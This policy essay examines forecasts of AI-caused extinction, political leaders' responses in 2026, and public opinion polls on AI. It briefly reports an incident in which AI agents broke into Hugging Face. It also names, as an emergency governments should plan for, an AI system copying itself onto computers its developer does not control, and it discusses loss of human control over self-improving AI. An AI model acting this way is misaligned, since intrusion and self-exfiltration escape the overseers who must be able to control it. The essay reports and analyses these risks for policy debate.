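Experience will only slowly show which forecasts of extinction are right, because no one could learn from an extinction and a safe decade is weak evidence. Suppose a minister gives equal credence to a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction over ten years at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 0.1 per cent. If ten years pass safely, the minister's credence in the pessimist should fall only from 50 to 47 per cent, because both forecasters thought survival likely.

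The form of a question can affect the answers more than the choice of respondents does. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked members of the public about the chance of extinction in two ways. People who answered in percentages typically said a few per cent. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events, typically gave a chance below one in ten million. Wording can also lead to reporting errors. The institute's panel predicted what share of panellists would later say that a scenario had come true, but the institute at first reported the answers as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the error in *Introducing LEAP*.

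Averaging many answers helps if people make independent mistakes, because overestimates and underestimates then cancel out. It does not remove a mistake that they share. If σ is the typical error of one forecaster, ρ the correlation between any two forecasters' errors and *N* the number of forecasters, then

typical error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

The average of 1,321 forecasts is about 36 times as accurate as one person's forecast if the forecasters' errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is only a little more than twice as accurate, and adding another million people would barely improve it.

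AI researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and know one another's published estimates, so their errors are probably correlated, and some of those who say "10 per cent" may be repeating one another. Language models are an extreme example. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably repeat what is in their training data, including published polls of experts.

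### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Forecasters do have a track record on the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

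The same pattern appeared in the 2022 tournament. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

Forecasters have not always been too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones from AI Impacts' first survey, of 352 experts, and judged the predictions "just right" overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median forecasts for that year were close. For example, the forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7. However, forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been slower than in their own scenario, at about 65 per cent of its pace, a figure they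 later revised to about 75 per cent. Todd's finding is therefore strongest for the most recent period, when progress sped up.

One argument for raising estimates of catastrophe is that the superforecasters, who were least worried about extinction, also underestimated AI progress most. If they thought AI was safe partly because they expected it to stay weak, they should now be more worried. Faster progress also leaves less time to solve alignment, and Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 per cent depended partly on researchers having decades to do so.

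But someone who was wrong about mathematics tests could still be right about human extinction. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society absorbs even very capable technology slowly. Both sides of the paired study thought very powerful AI was likely this century, so they did not mainly disagree about how soon it would arrive.

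The errors should probably change near-term estimates more than long-term ones. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AI could outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work. Someone who shares that view might put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, all of it from such systems. Becoming certain that the systems will arrive would raise that estimate only to 3.75 per cent, unless a faster arrival also made each system more dangerous. But the chance of a disaster in the next ten years, which is more relevant to a president with three years left in office, could rise many times over, because much of the risk would move forward from the second half of the century.

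### How small a risk deserves a leader's attention

Governments already plan for dangers with very low probabilities. The Dutch built the sea defences of central Holland to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. Spreading the forecasts for AI evenly over the years they cover makes a rough comparison possible:

| Danger | Chance per year | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Storm too severe for central Holland's sea defences | 1 in 10,000 | Design standard, from records of past storms |
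| Severe damage to the core of a US nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 per reactor | Regulator's target, checked with engineering models |
| Asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe | 1 in 100 million | Philosopher Toby Ord, from craters and telescope surveys |
| AI causing extinction: tournament superforecasters | 1 in 20,000 | Judgement |
| AI causing extinction: tournament AI experts | 1 in 2,600 | Judgement |
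| AI killing all humans: Hubinger | More than 1 in 100 | Judgement |

Even the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent, spread over the years to 2100, is half the yearly flood risk for which the Dutch built their dykes, and a flood in Holland would leave the rest of the world unharmed. A 0.38 per cent chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 31 million expected deaths, or about 400,000 a year until 2100, compared with about 600,000 a year from malaria.

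Sceptics can fairly object that the figures in the last three rows are much less reliable than those above them. Leaders don't have time to act on every one-in-20,000 guess. But few other dangers rank so high even among people who doubt them. Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over a century, some of which *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces, include 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Governments have large programmes for the other three.

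The exact probability matters much more for some decisions than for others. An earlier example assumed that advanced AI would save 6 million lives a year. If a delay removed the whole risk of extinction, and only people alive today counted, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would justify waiting about five years, the experts' 3 per cent about 41 years, and Hubinger's figure more than a century. Anyone deciding on a permanent ban therefore needs to know which estimate is nearest the truth, but any of the three would easily justify paying for inspectors or holding a day of talks with China.

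Security officials already seem uneasy about the balance between American leadership in AI and the risk of catastrophe. In a 2026 survey of national security practitioners, 61 per cent thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the most they would accept to keep pushing for that leadership, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. They answered before the summer's incidents became public.

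Whether a leader should handle a risk depends on more than its size. Ord considers nuclear war a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe, but presidents prepare for it personally because only they can order a launch and they may have only minutes to decide.

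## What national leaders have said and done

An American president has a rehearsed procedure for nuclear war, and an aide carrying the launch equipment follows the president everywhere. Leaders prepare for almost no other danger in this way, so it would be an unreasonable standard for AI. A more modest test of whether a leader pays adequate attention to existential risk from AI has six parts:

- Has the leader stated the risk in public?
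- Has the leader made a named person or body responsible for it?
- Does that body have the money and staff to do the work?
- Has the leader sought the legal powers the work requires?
- Has the government planned for defined emergencies, such as an AI system copying itself to computers that its developer does not control?
- Has the leader raised the risk with other leaders?

Emergency planning is perhaps the easiest of these to neglect, because nobody notices a missing plan until they need it. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises a paper in which RAND, an American policy research organisation, advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, since much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. The options include "break-glass plans" for crises, technology for verifying possible agreements, and officials who know enough about AI to regulate it.

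People who accept all six questions can still disagree about how much is enough. A committee and a testing budget will seem far too small to someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, but may seem generous to someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times lower, especially if the leader also has a war or a failing health service to deal with. People can also disagree about whether paying attention requires being worried. A president who listens to the warnings and decides they are wrong has paid attention in one sense, but the test cannot show whether he listened well.

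### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, was among the first national leaders to build a policy around the risk. In October 2023 he warned that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but said people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also put £100 million into the team that became the AI Security Institute. But he said Britain would not rush to regulate, so the institute needed companies' consent to test their models before release.

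President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Any president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, and Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

Later summits focused less on catastrophic risk, as their names suggest. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley was followed by an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. In Paris the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety, and President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement. In New Delhi the Indian hosts concentrated on spreading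 the benefits of AI to more countries, while the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Trump was therefore repeating his administration's existing position in September 2026, although the warnings he was answering had become much stronger.

### The warnings of September 2026

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned. He wrote on X that his former employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by hurrying to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, as Constantin reports, and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Colleagues at both companies then published their own fears, including Hubinger's estimate. Coxon was in a good position to know what his colleagues believed, and several of them confirmed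 it under their own names, though his resignation does not make the forecast more accurate.

On 12 September Dario Amodei set out a three-step framework for pacing AI development to give people more time to manage the risks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman endorsed it immediately, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Industries usually ask governments to leave them alone, so public support for a slower pace from the heads of three rival companies gave a president who wanted to act unusually good political cover.

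On 10 September, reporters asked Trump whether he had concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was worried that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win the AI race, and he put its lead over China at about a year. Three days later he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). On 14 September, Hagstrom (2026) reported in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* that Trump had replied to Amodei by saying AI would bring "more good than bad".

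Later that day, American time, he posted his fullest answer on Truth Social, his social network. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that his administration had used it to stop Amodei from doing bad things.

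The fear of losing to China is the most serious of these points. If the United States slowed down and China did not, Americans might lose the benefits of faster development and still face the danger from systems built under a rival government. But a president who believed the United States had a one-year lead could let companies spend several months on safety work and still expect to stay in front.

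The claim of a conspiracy has much less support. The people who gave the warnings spoke publicly, and one of them was Musk, who had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. Existing criminal law is also a weak safeguard against the largest risks, because prosecutors usually act after the harm is done.

Trump rejects the premise that AI is an existential threat, but in his remark about the president as guardrail he accepts an extreme form of the conclusion that a national leader should be in charge of it.

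### Leaders at the United Nations

World leaders met in New York the following week for the opening of the UN General Assembly. On Monday 21 September a scientific panel on AI that the UN supports warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Aguirre. On the same day Finland and Norway led a group of governments in a joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They wanted:

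- companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks;
- governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

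The third request comes close to planning for a defined emergency, because it links a meeting of governments to something that testers could measure. But the signatories did not specify any thresholds, and "explore creating" does not commit anyone to founding an institution. They also did not mention extinction. They wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" and cited scientists and executives as warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage it.

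The signatories were 22 people from 20 countries and the European Commission, though reports often describe them as 22 countries. Three were foreign ministers. The prime ministers of Australia, Canada, Denmark, Singapore and Spain signed, as did the German chancellor and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The office of Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had learned of OpenAI's Medicare breach two days earlier. The original list included no one from the United States, China or Britain. None of the signatories governed a country where a leading frontier developer has its headquarters, so they were mostly asking companies based in other countries to change.

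That does not leave them powerless. Aguirre, responding for the Future of Life Institute, proposed that every country bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. A developer could give up Iceland's market at fairly little cost, but would find it much harder to give up the European Union's.

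On Tuesday the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. Macron and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, pressed for stronger controls. On Wednesday Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

Trump, who also spoke on Tuesday, took the opposite position, saying that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He announced that US government documents would now call it "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, noted that the speech came days after Geoffrey Hinton had told senators that Congress had about a year to act. Stan could not find an official transcript, and news organisations'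 versions of the speech differ in places.

In the unofficial transcript in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Trump comes closest to giving an argument against the extinction warnings when he says that the people who now expect AI to "kill us all" are the same people who once said that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. It is reasonable to be suspicious of people who repeatedly raise false alarms. But Hinton, Amodei and Musk did not become known for predicting that climate change would kill everyone by a certain date, so the comparison gives little reason to doubt their warnings about AI.

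Trump's speech was less consistent than its headlines suggested. He promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in", but also said that law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to do that". He twice spoke of being careful and promised that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely, but he did not say what would make the department intervene.

### From "super" to "too super"

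In October, Trump signed an order on the new name and called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, although the order binds only government agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*). By November he was also using the term "superior intelligence".

The new name is almost the same as "superintelligence", which researchers already use for the far more capable AI that many of them want governments to delay. If official documents use the new name for a program that sorts tax returns, officials will find it harder to write, or even discuss, a rule that applies only to the dangerous kind of AI.

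Trump then began to qualify his enthusiasm. In mid-October he said that super intelligence could sometimes become "too super" and that "we need to watch" for this, according to a Russian translation published by the Russian state broadcaster RT (*Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»*, 2026). The phrase came up again in November, according to the forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), whose title quotes Trump as saying "It may be too super". On 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

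Trump's language has changed since September, when he said that a clever president was the only guardrail AI needed. But "too super" could refer to extinction, to job losses or to a model that hackers misuse, and he has not withdrawn his statement that extinction does not concern him. He had used the phrase by 15 October, so the November meeting with Xi cannot have prompted it. The remark may be most useful to US officials who want to prepare for a loss of control, because they can now cite the president.

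Other critics worry more about the role Trump gives himself than about how seriously he takes the danger. In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, The Steady State and Cash (2026) ask who may govern AI if people see it as a superior intelligence instead of something humans made, and why Trump seems to believe that he alone should. The Steady State is a group of former US national security officials. A president could pay more attention to the danger of AI while the danger of concentrated power grew.

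### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham gave the starkest warning of the year from the head of a major government. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons' select committees, that AI might soon improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The AI Security Institute published its letter to him the same day.

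Burnham's written statement describes the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point", but he told the committee "We're at the tipping point", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, when Britain will chair the group. The difference between his two statements matters because that timetable is fast for diplomacy if the tipping point is some years away, but very slow if it has already arrived.

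Burnham wants governments to agree on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

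A government could write the second and third guardrails into law next year and inspect companies for compliance. The first describes solved alignment and reliable human control, which no developer can yet promise, and signing the compact would not change that. The compact might still give the first guardrail some force by banning developers from building systems they cannot show they can reliably control, but Burnham has not proposed that. None of the four guardrails limits how capable a model may be or how fast companies may proceed. ABC News reports that he also wants human control "at every level" of AI development, which, taken literally, would rule out recursive self-improvement.

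At home, Burnham is setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This makes someone with authority over every department responsible for the risk, but he has also asked the committee to unlock AI's opportunities, and the two tasks will sometimes conflict. On the Saturday before his announcement, he asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do.

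The Budget provided another £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The money also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it should not all be counted as spending to prevent extinction. The government has not said how much will go to testing frontier models. Burnham's most concrete orders also concern cyberattacks. They include an investigation of the attack on the work and pensions ministry, a review of every department's defences, and a bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours.

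He has been slower to seek powers over the companies that build AI. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had urged one in September. One argument for this order is that most frontier developers are American, so a British law might do little more than keep their models out of Britain. But an international agreement may never come. The G20 works by consensus, and its members include China and the United States, whose president rejects international control. Only five of its 19 member countries signed the September call. A compact that all G20 members could accept might contain little beyond the almost undisputed principle that humans should stay in control.

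### Brussels and Beijing

European Union leaders have spoken about the risk of extinction from AI for longer than most other leaders. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement to the European Parliament. In September 2026, before Trump and Xi met, the Commission called for global rules, and von der Leyen signed the call that Finland and Norway led. Unlike Trump and Burnham, the EU already has a law that requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents.

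Europe has limited influence because it has few frontier developers and cannot negotiate with Washington or Beijing as a single state with one army and one intelligence service. Some of its leaders have tried to make up for this by working directly with the companies. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents. Stubb joined by video. The pledge repeats much of what leaders had asked for in September, but it is an advance because companies joined in making it.

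On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay on the practical problems of governing AI worldwide. The essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to the post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

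It is uncertain how much the essay reveals about Xi's own thinking. *Qiushi*'s editors do not print views that embarrass the leadership, but some readers take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term it uses can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and the essay does not recommend slowing down. Chinese companies have not taken it as an instruction to stop. Zhipu, one of the country's leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". One writer has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but have thought less about systems far beyond it.

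Xi himself has spoken in more general terms. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The *Qiushi* essay still counts against Trump's claim that warnings about AI please only China, because a journal of the Chinese leadership published such a warning soon afterwards.

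China's leaders do not face competitive elections, which makes their attention to AI harder to interpret. Public concern that might move a British or American leader affects them only indirectly, through fear of unrest or criticism within the Party. They could impose a slowdown without persuading the public and abandon it without explaining why, and outsiders would have few parliamentary questions or published budgets to check. Von der Leyen is somewhere in between, because voters do not directly elect the Commission's president, but national leaders nominate her and the European Parliament confirms the choice.

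### What parliaments discuss

Leaders' speeches about AI attract attention partly because they are rare. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) measures how often elected politicians discuss AI in their ordinary work. It covers 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual search for words connected with AI, automation and related technologies found 19,411 speeches. Their share of all speeches rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent, or about one in 59, in the first four months of 2026.

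Chueri and Törnberg, who were studying the politics of work, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, to identify 5,317 speeches that linked AI to jobs, skills, wages or working conditions. A person independently classified 538 speeches and agreed with the model on about 98 per cent of them. The share of AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18 to 34 per cent. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that work accounts for about three-fifths of the increase in talk about AI. Speeches on all other aspects of AI combined, from deepfakes and schools to extinction, rose only from about 0.87 to 1.13 per cent of debate.

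The study gives no figure for how often parliaments discuss existential risk, but its results put a low upper limit on it. The study ends before the Hugging Face incident and the September warnings, and the share may have risen considerably since. Frequency is also not a very good measure of seriousness. Few members of parliament talk about nuclear command systems in a typical week, but governments take those systems seriously.

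After allowing for country, year and type of party, Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour investment in it. Across all parties, 55 per cent of the responses speakers proposed involved enabling or investing in AI, and 22 per cent involved regulating or restricting it. Governments are responsible for growth and public services, so their members have reason to promote AI whatever they privately think of the risks. This makes Burnham's warning more notable and helps explain why he gave his committee a second task.

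### Is this enough?

The table applies the six questions to the four governments with the most influence over frontier AI or the rules for it.

| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the risk | Trump denies any concern about extinction, but says AI "may be too super" | Burnham warns of a tipping point | Von der Leyen has cited extinction since 2023 | A Party journal warns about human survival; Xi is more general |
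| Names someone responsible | Trump points to himself and the Justice Department | A Cabinet committee under Burnham | The Commission's AI Office | Several bodies share the work |
| Provides money and staff | About $10 million a year for the testing institute | About eight times as much for its institute, plus part of £500 million | More than 100 staff in the AI Office | Little public information |
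| Seeks legal powers | Trump says existing powers are enough | Burnham puts an international agreement first | A law already applies | Rules cover AI services for the public |
| Plans for defined emergencies | No public trigger for action | Detailed plans for cyberattacks only | Developers must report serious incidents | Xi has called for a response system |
| Raises it with other leaders | Yes, with Xi | Yes, through the G20 | Yes, in the September call | Yes, with Trump |

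Supporters of Trump's approach can argue that the United States is already paying enough attention to the issue. The president has discussed AI repeatedly, the Justice Department can act against companies that break the law, and intelligence agencies may be doing secret work. Supporters can add that more alarm would be excessive because it could produce rules that let China pull ahead.

The testing budget is the weakest point in that defence. ABC News puts the US institute's allocation at about $10 million a year, or about 3 cents per American, while Britain spends more than a dollar per person on its own institute. Richard Posner valued the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. At that value, spending $10 million a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the annual risk by one in 60 million. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were the least worried group, and they put the risk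 at the equivalent of about one in 20,000 a year. Even by their estimate, the institute would justify its cost by removing a three-thousandth of the risk. More money would not necessarily bring proportionally more safety, since few people have the skills to test frontier models. But a larger testing budget and a plan for a serious loss of control would not slow American companies down or require Trump to fear extinction. The US gives both too little attention, even by the standards of someone who agrees with him about the race.

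Britain does better on almost every question, though critics could reasonably say that Burnham is overdoing it. He has made AI the main goal of a G20 year that could have gone to debt, trade or climate change, based on a forecast that his own advisers call highly uncertain. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has sounded much less alarmed about existential risk. Critics could also say the opposite, that Burnham's actions are too weak for his words. He believes the world is at a tipping point and a parliamentary committee is asking for a bill, so one might expect him to introduce it. The second criticism seems stronger, because a bill giving the institute a right to test models would be useful under a wide range of views about the danger, and Parliament could pass it while the diplomacy continued.

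The argument that attention is already excessive is stronger for the European Union. Its law imposes costs on companies that use or build AI in Europe, while the systems that worry people most come from elsewhere. But their developers want European customers, and until the United States or China adopts a similar law, European officials may be among the few with a legal right to ask what a developer knows about its most dangerous model. The EU's attention would look inadequate mainly in a crisis, when 27 governments might have to agree on a response within days.

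Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can score China with much confidence, because the public does not know whether the leadership has decided anything about superintelligence. The *Qiushi* essay and Xi's call for early warning are more encouraging than silence would be, and Chinese officials can act quickly once the leadership makes a decision.

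## Opinion polls and the 2026 US elections

Elected leaders need to know whether voters want them to act on AI and whether voters would reward them for it. A poll can measure how worried people are about AI, whether they support a particular policy, or how much AI matters to them compared with other issues (its political salience). None of these measures how dangerous AI is, since most voters know less about it than experts, whose own forecasts disagree widely.

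### Worry, support and priority

In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). That figure combines people who strongly fear extinction with people who had barely considered it before the poll. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64 per cent of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Some of the 64 per cent may have been thinking of extinction, and others of electricity prices or the effect on their children's schoolwork.

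Support for regulation is even broader. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, taken on 24–27 September, in which 91 per cent considered guardrails on AI important. Guardrails are hard to oppose, however, and respondents can interpret the word as they like. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, which is more informative because the question mentioned a trade-off.

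People who support safety standards may still oppose a pause. A CNBC poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), found that nearly 55 per cent of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement preferred that companies keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 per cent preferred a pause.

British public opinion looks similar to American. In January 2025 YouGov polled more than 2,000 British adults, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. The poll is only a rough guide, because it is almost two years old and was paid for by ControlAI, a campaign group. Opinion differs more between continents. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. An Indian prime minister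 who promotes AI may therefore be following public opinion as closely as a British one who warns about it.

Voters give AI much less priority than these levels of worry might suggest. The table compares AI with the leading issues in polls from October 2026. The figures come from EconoTimes, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026), and *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026). Khatib does not name the pollster but appears to use Gallup's results.

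| Poll | Question | Leading issue | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October, 1,119 adults | Is this among the most important issues for your vote? | Economy, 85% | 35% |
| AP-NORC, same poll, registered voters | Should this be one of the next Congress's highest priorities? | Cost of living, about 80% | New AI laws, about 40% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October, registered voters | Is this extremely important to your vote for Congress? | Economy and health care, 50% each | Data-centre construction, 30% |

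Thirty-five per cent is a large share, but respondents could choose AI without giving up any other issue. The economy, the cost of living, health care, the war with Iran and AI together received 337 per cent, so the average respondent chose more than three of those five. When a question allows only one answer, the other issues leave a much smaller share for AI. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the five days before the vote in which 48 per cent of registered voters named the cost of living as their top issue, leaving at most 52 per cent for all other issues combined.

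AI still ranked above some subjects that politicians talk about constantly. About as many voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority as wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and about twice as many as wanted Congress to support the president's agenda.

Small changes in wording can greatly change poll results. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that when Gallup asked what was "extremely important", only 50 per cent chose the economy, although it still ranked first. The polls were only weeks apart, so a change in opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. It is therefore safer to compare AI with other issues in the same poll than to compare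 its scores across polls. By that standard, data centres did well, reaching three-fifths of the economy's score in Gallup's poll, while AI in general reached about two-fifths in AP-NORC's.

Politicians act on what they believe voters care about. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6 per cent included AI or data centres, while 93 per cent included inflation and the cost of living. They answered before the Hugging Face incident and the September warnings, and may have judged voters correctly at the time.

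### One sentence, three audiences

Several surveys have used the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction word for word, which makes it an unusually good test of how much answers depend on who is asked. In the surveys Kestin and Soares compare, 70 per cent of US voters agreed with the sentence in July 2023, as did about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93 per cent of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on Yudkowsky and Soares's book in March 2026. Growing alarm about better models can't explain the whole pattern, because AI improved between the first two surveys but agreement was lower in the second.

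People also tend to agree with pollsters' statements, and they can agree with this one without considering what a government should neglect in order to work on AI. Making people choose between preventing extinction from AI and cutting hospital waiting times would better show how much the issue matters to them, and would almost certainly find lower support.

Kestin and Soares also tested whether hearing the arguments changes people's minds. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after. About 180 people attended, and the study compares the answers of the 89 whose two surveys could be matched.

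The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. The mean rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. The survey offered wide ranges, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people in the middle moved up one range. Agreement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to grow, and went from 93 to 96 per cent, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

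Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers also became more confident, possibly because the arguments cleared up their doubts or because an hour with a persuasive speaker made a difficult question seem simpler than it is.

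The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group. An audience that heard Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a normal technology might have moved just as far the other way. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after listening to Soares, who was also an author of the study. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the results exaggerate the effect. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people new to the subject can change their views quickly, but no evidence that they would change their votes.

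### Which worries have political weight

Data centres have turned AI into a local issue. The CNBC poll found that 63 per cent of voters did not want one nearby and 13 per cent did. The president is promoting data centres, but even among MAGA supporters, 40 per cent opposed having one within ten miles of their home and 29 per cent supported it. Quinnipiac found 72 per cent against a data centre in their community and 21 per cent in favour. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment in September, up from 41 per cent a year earlier, mostly because Democrats had become more worried.

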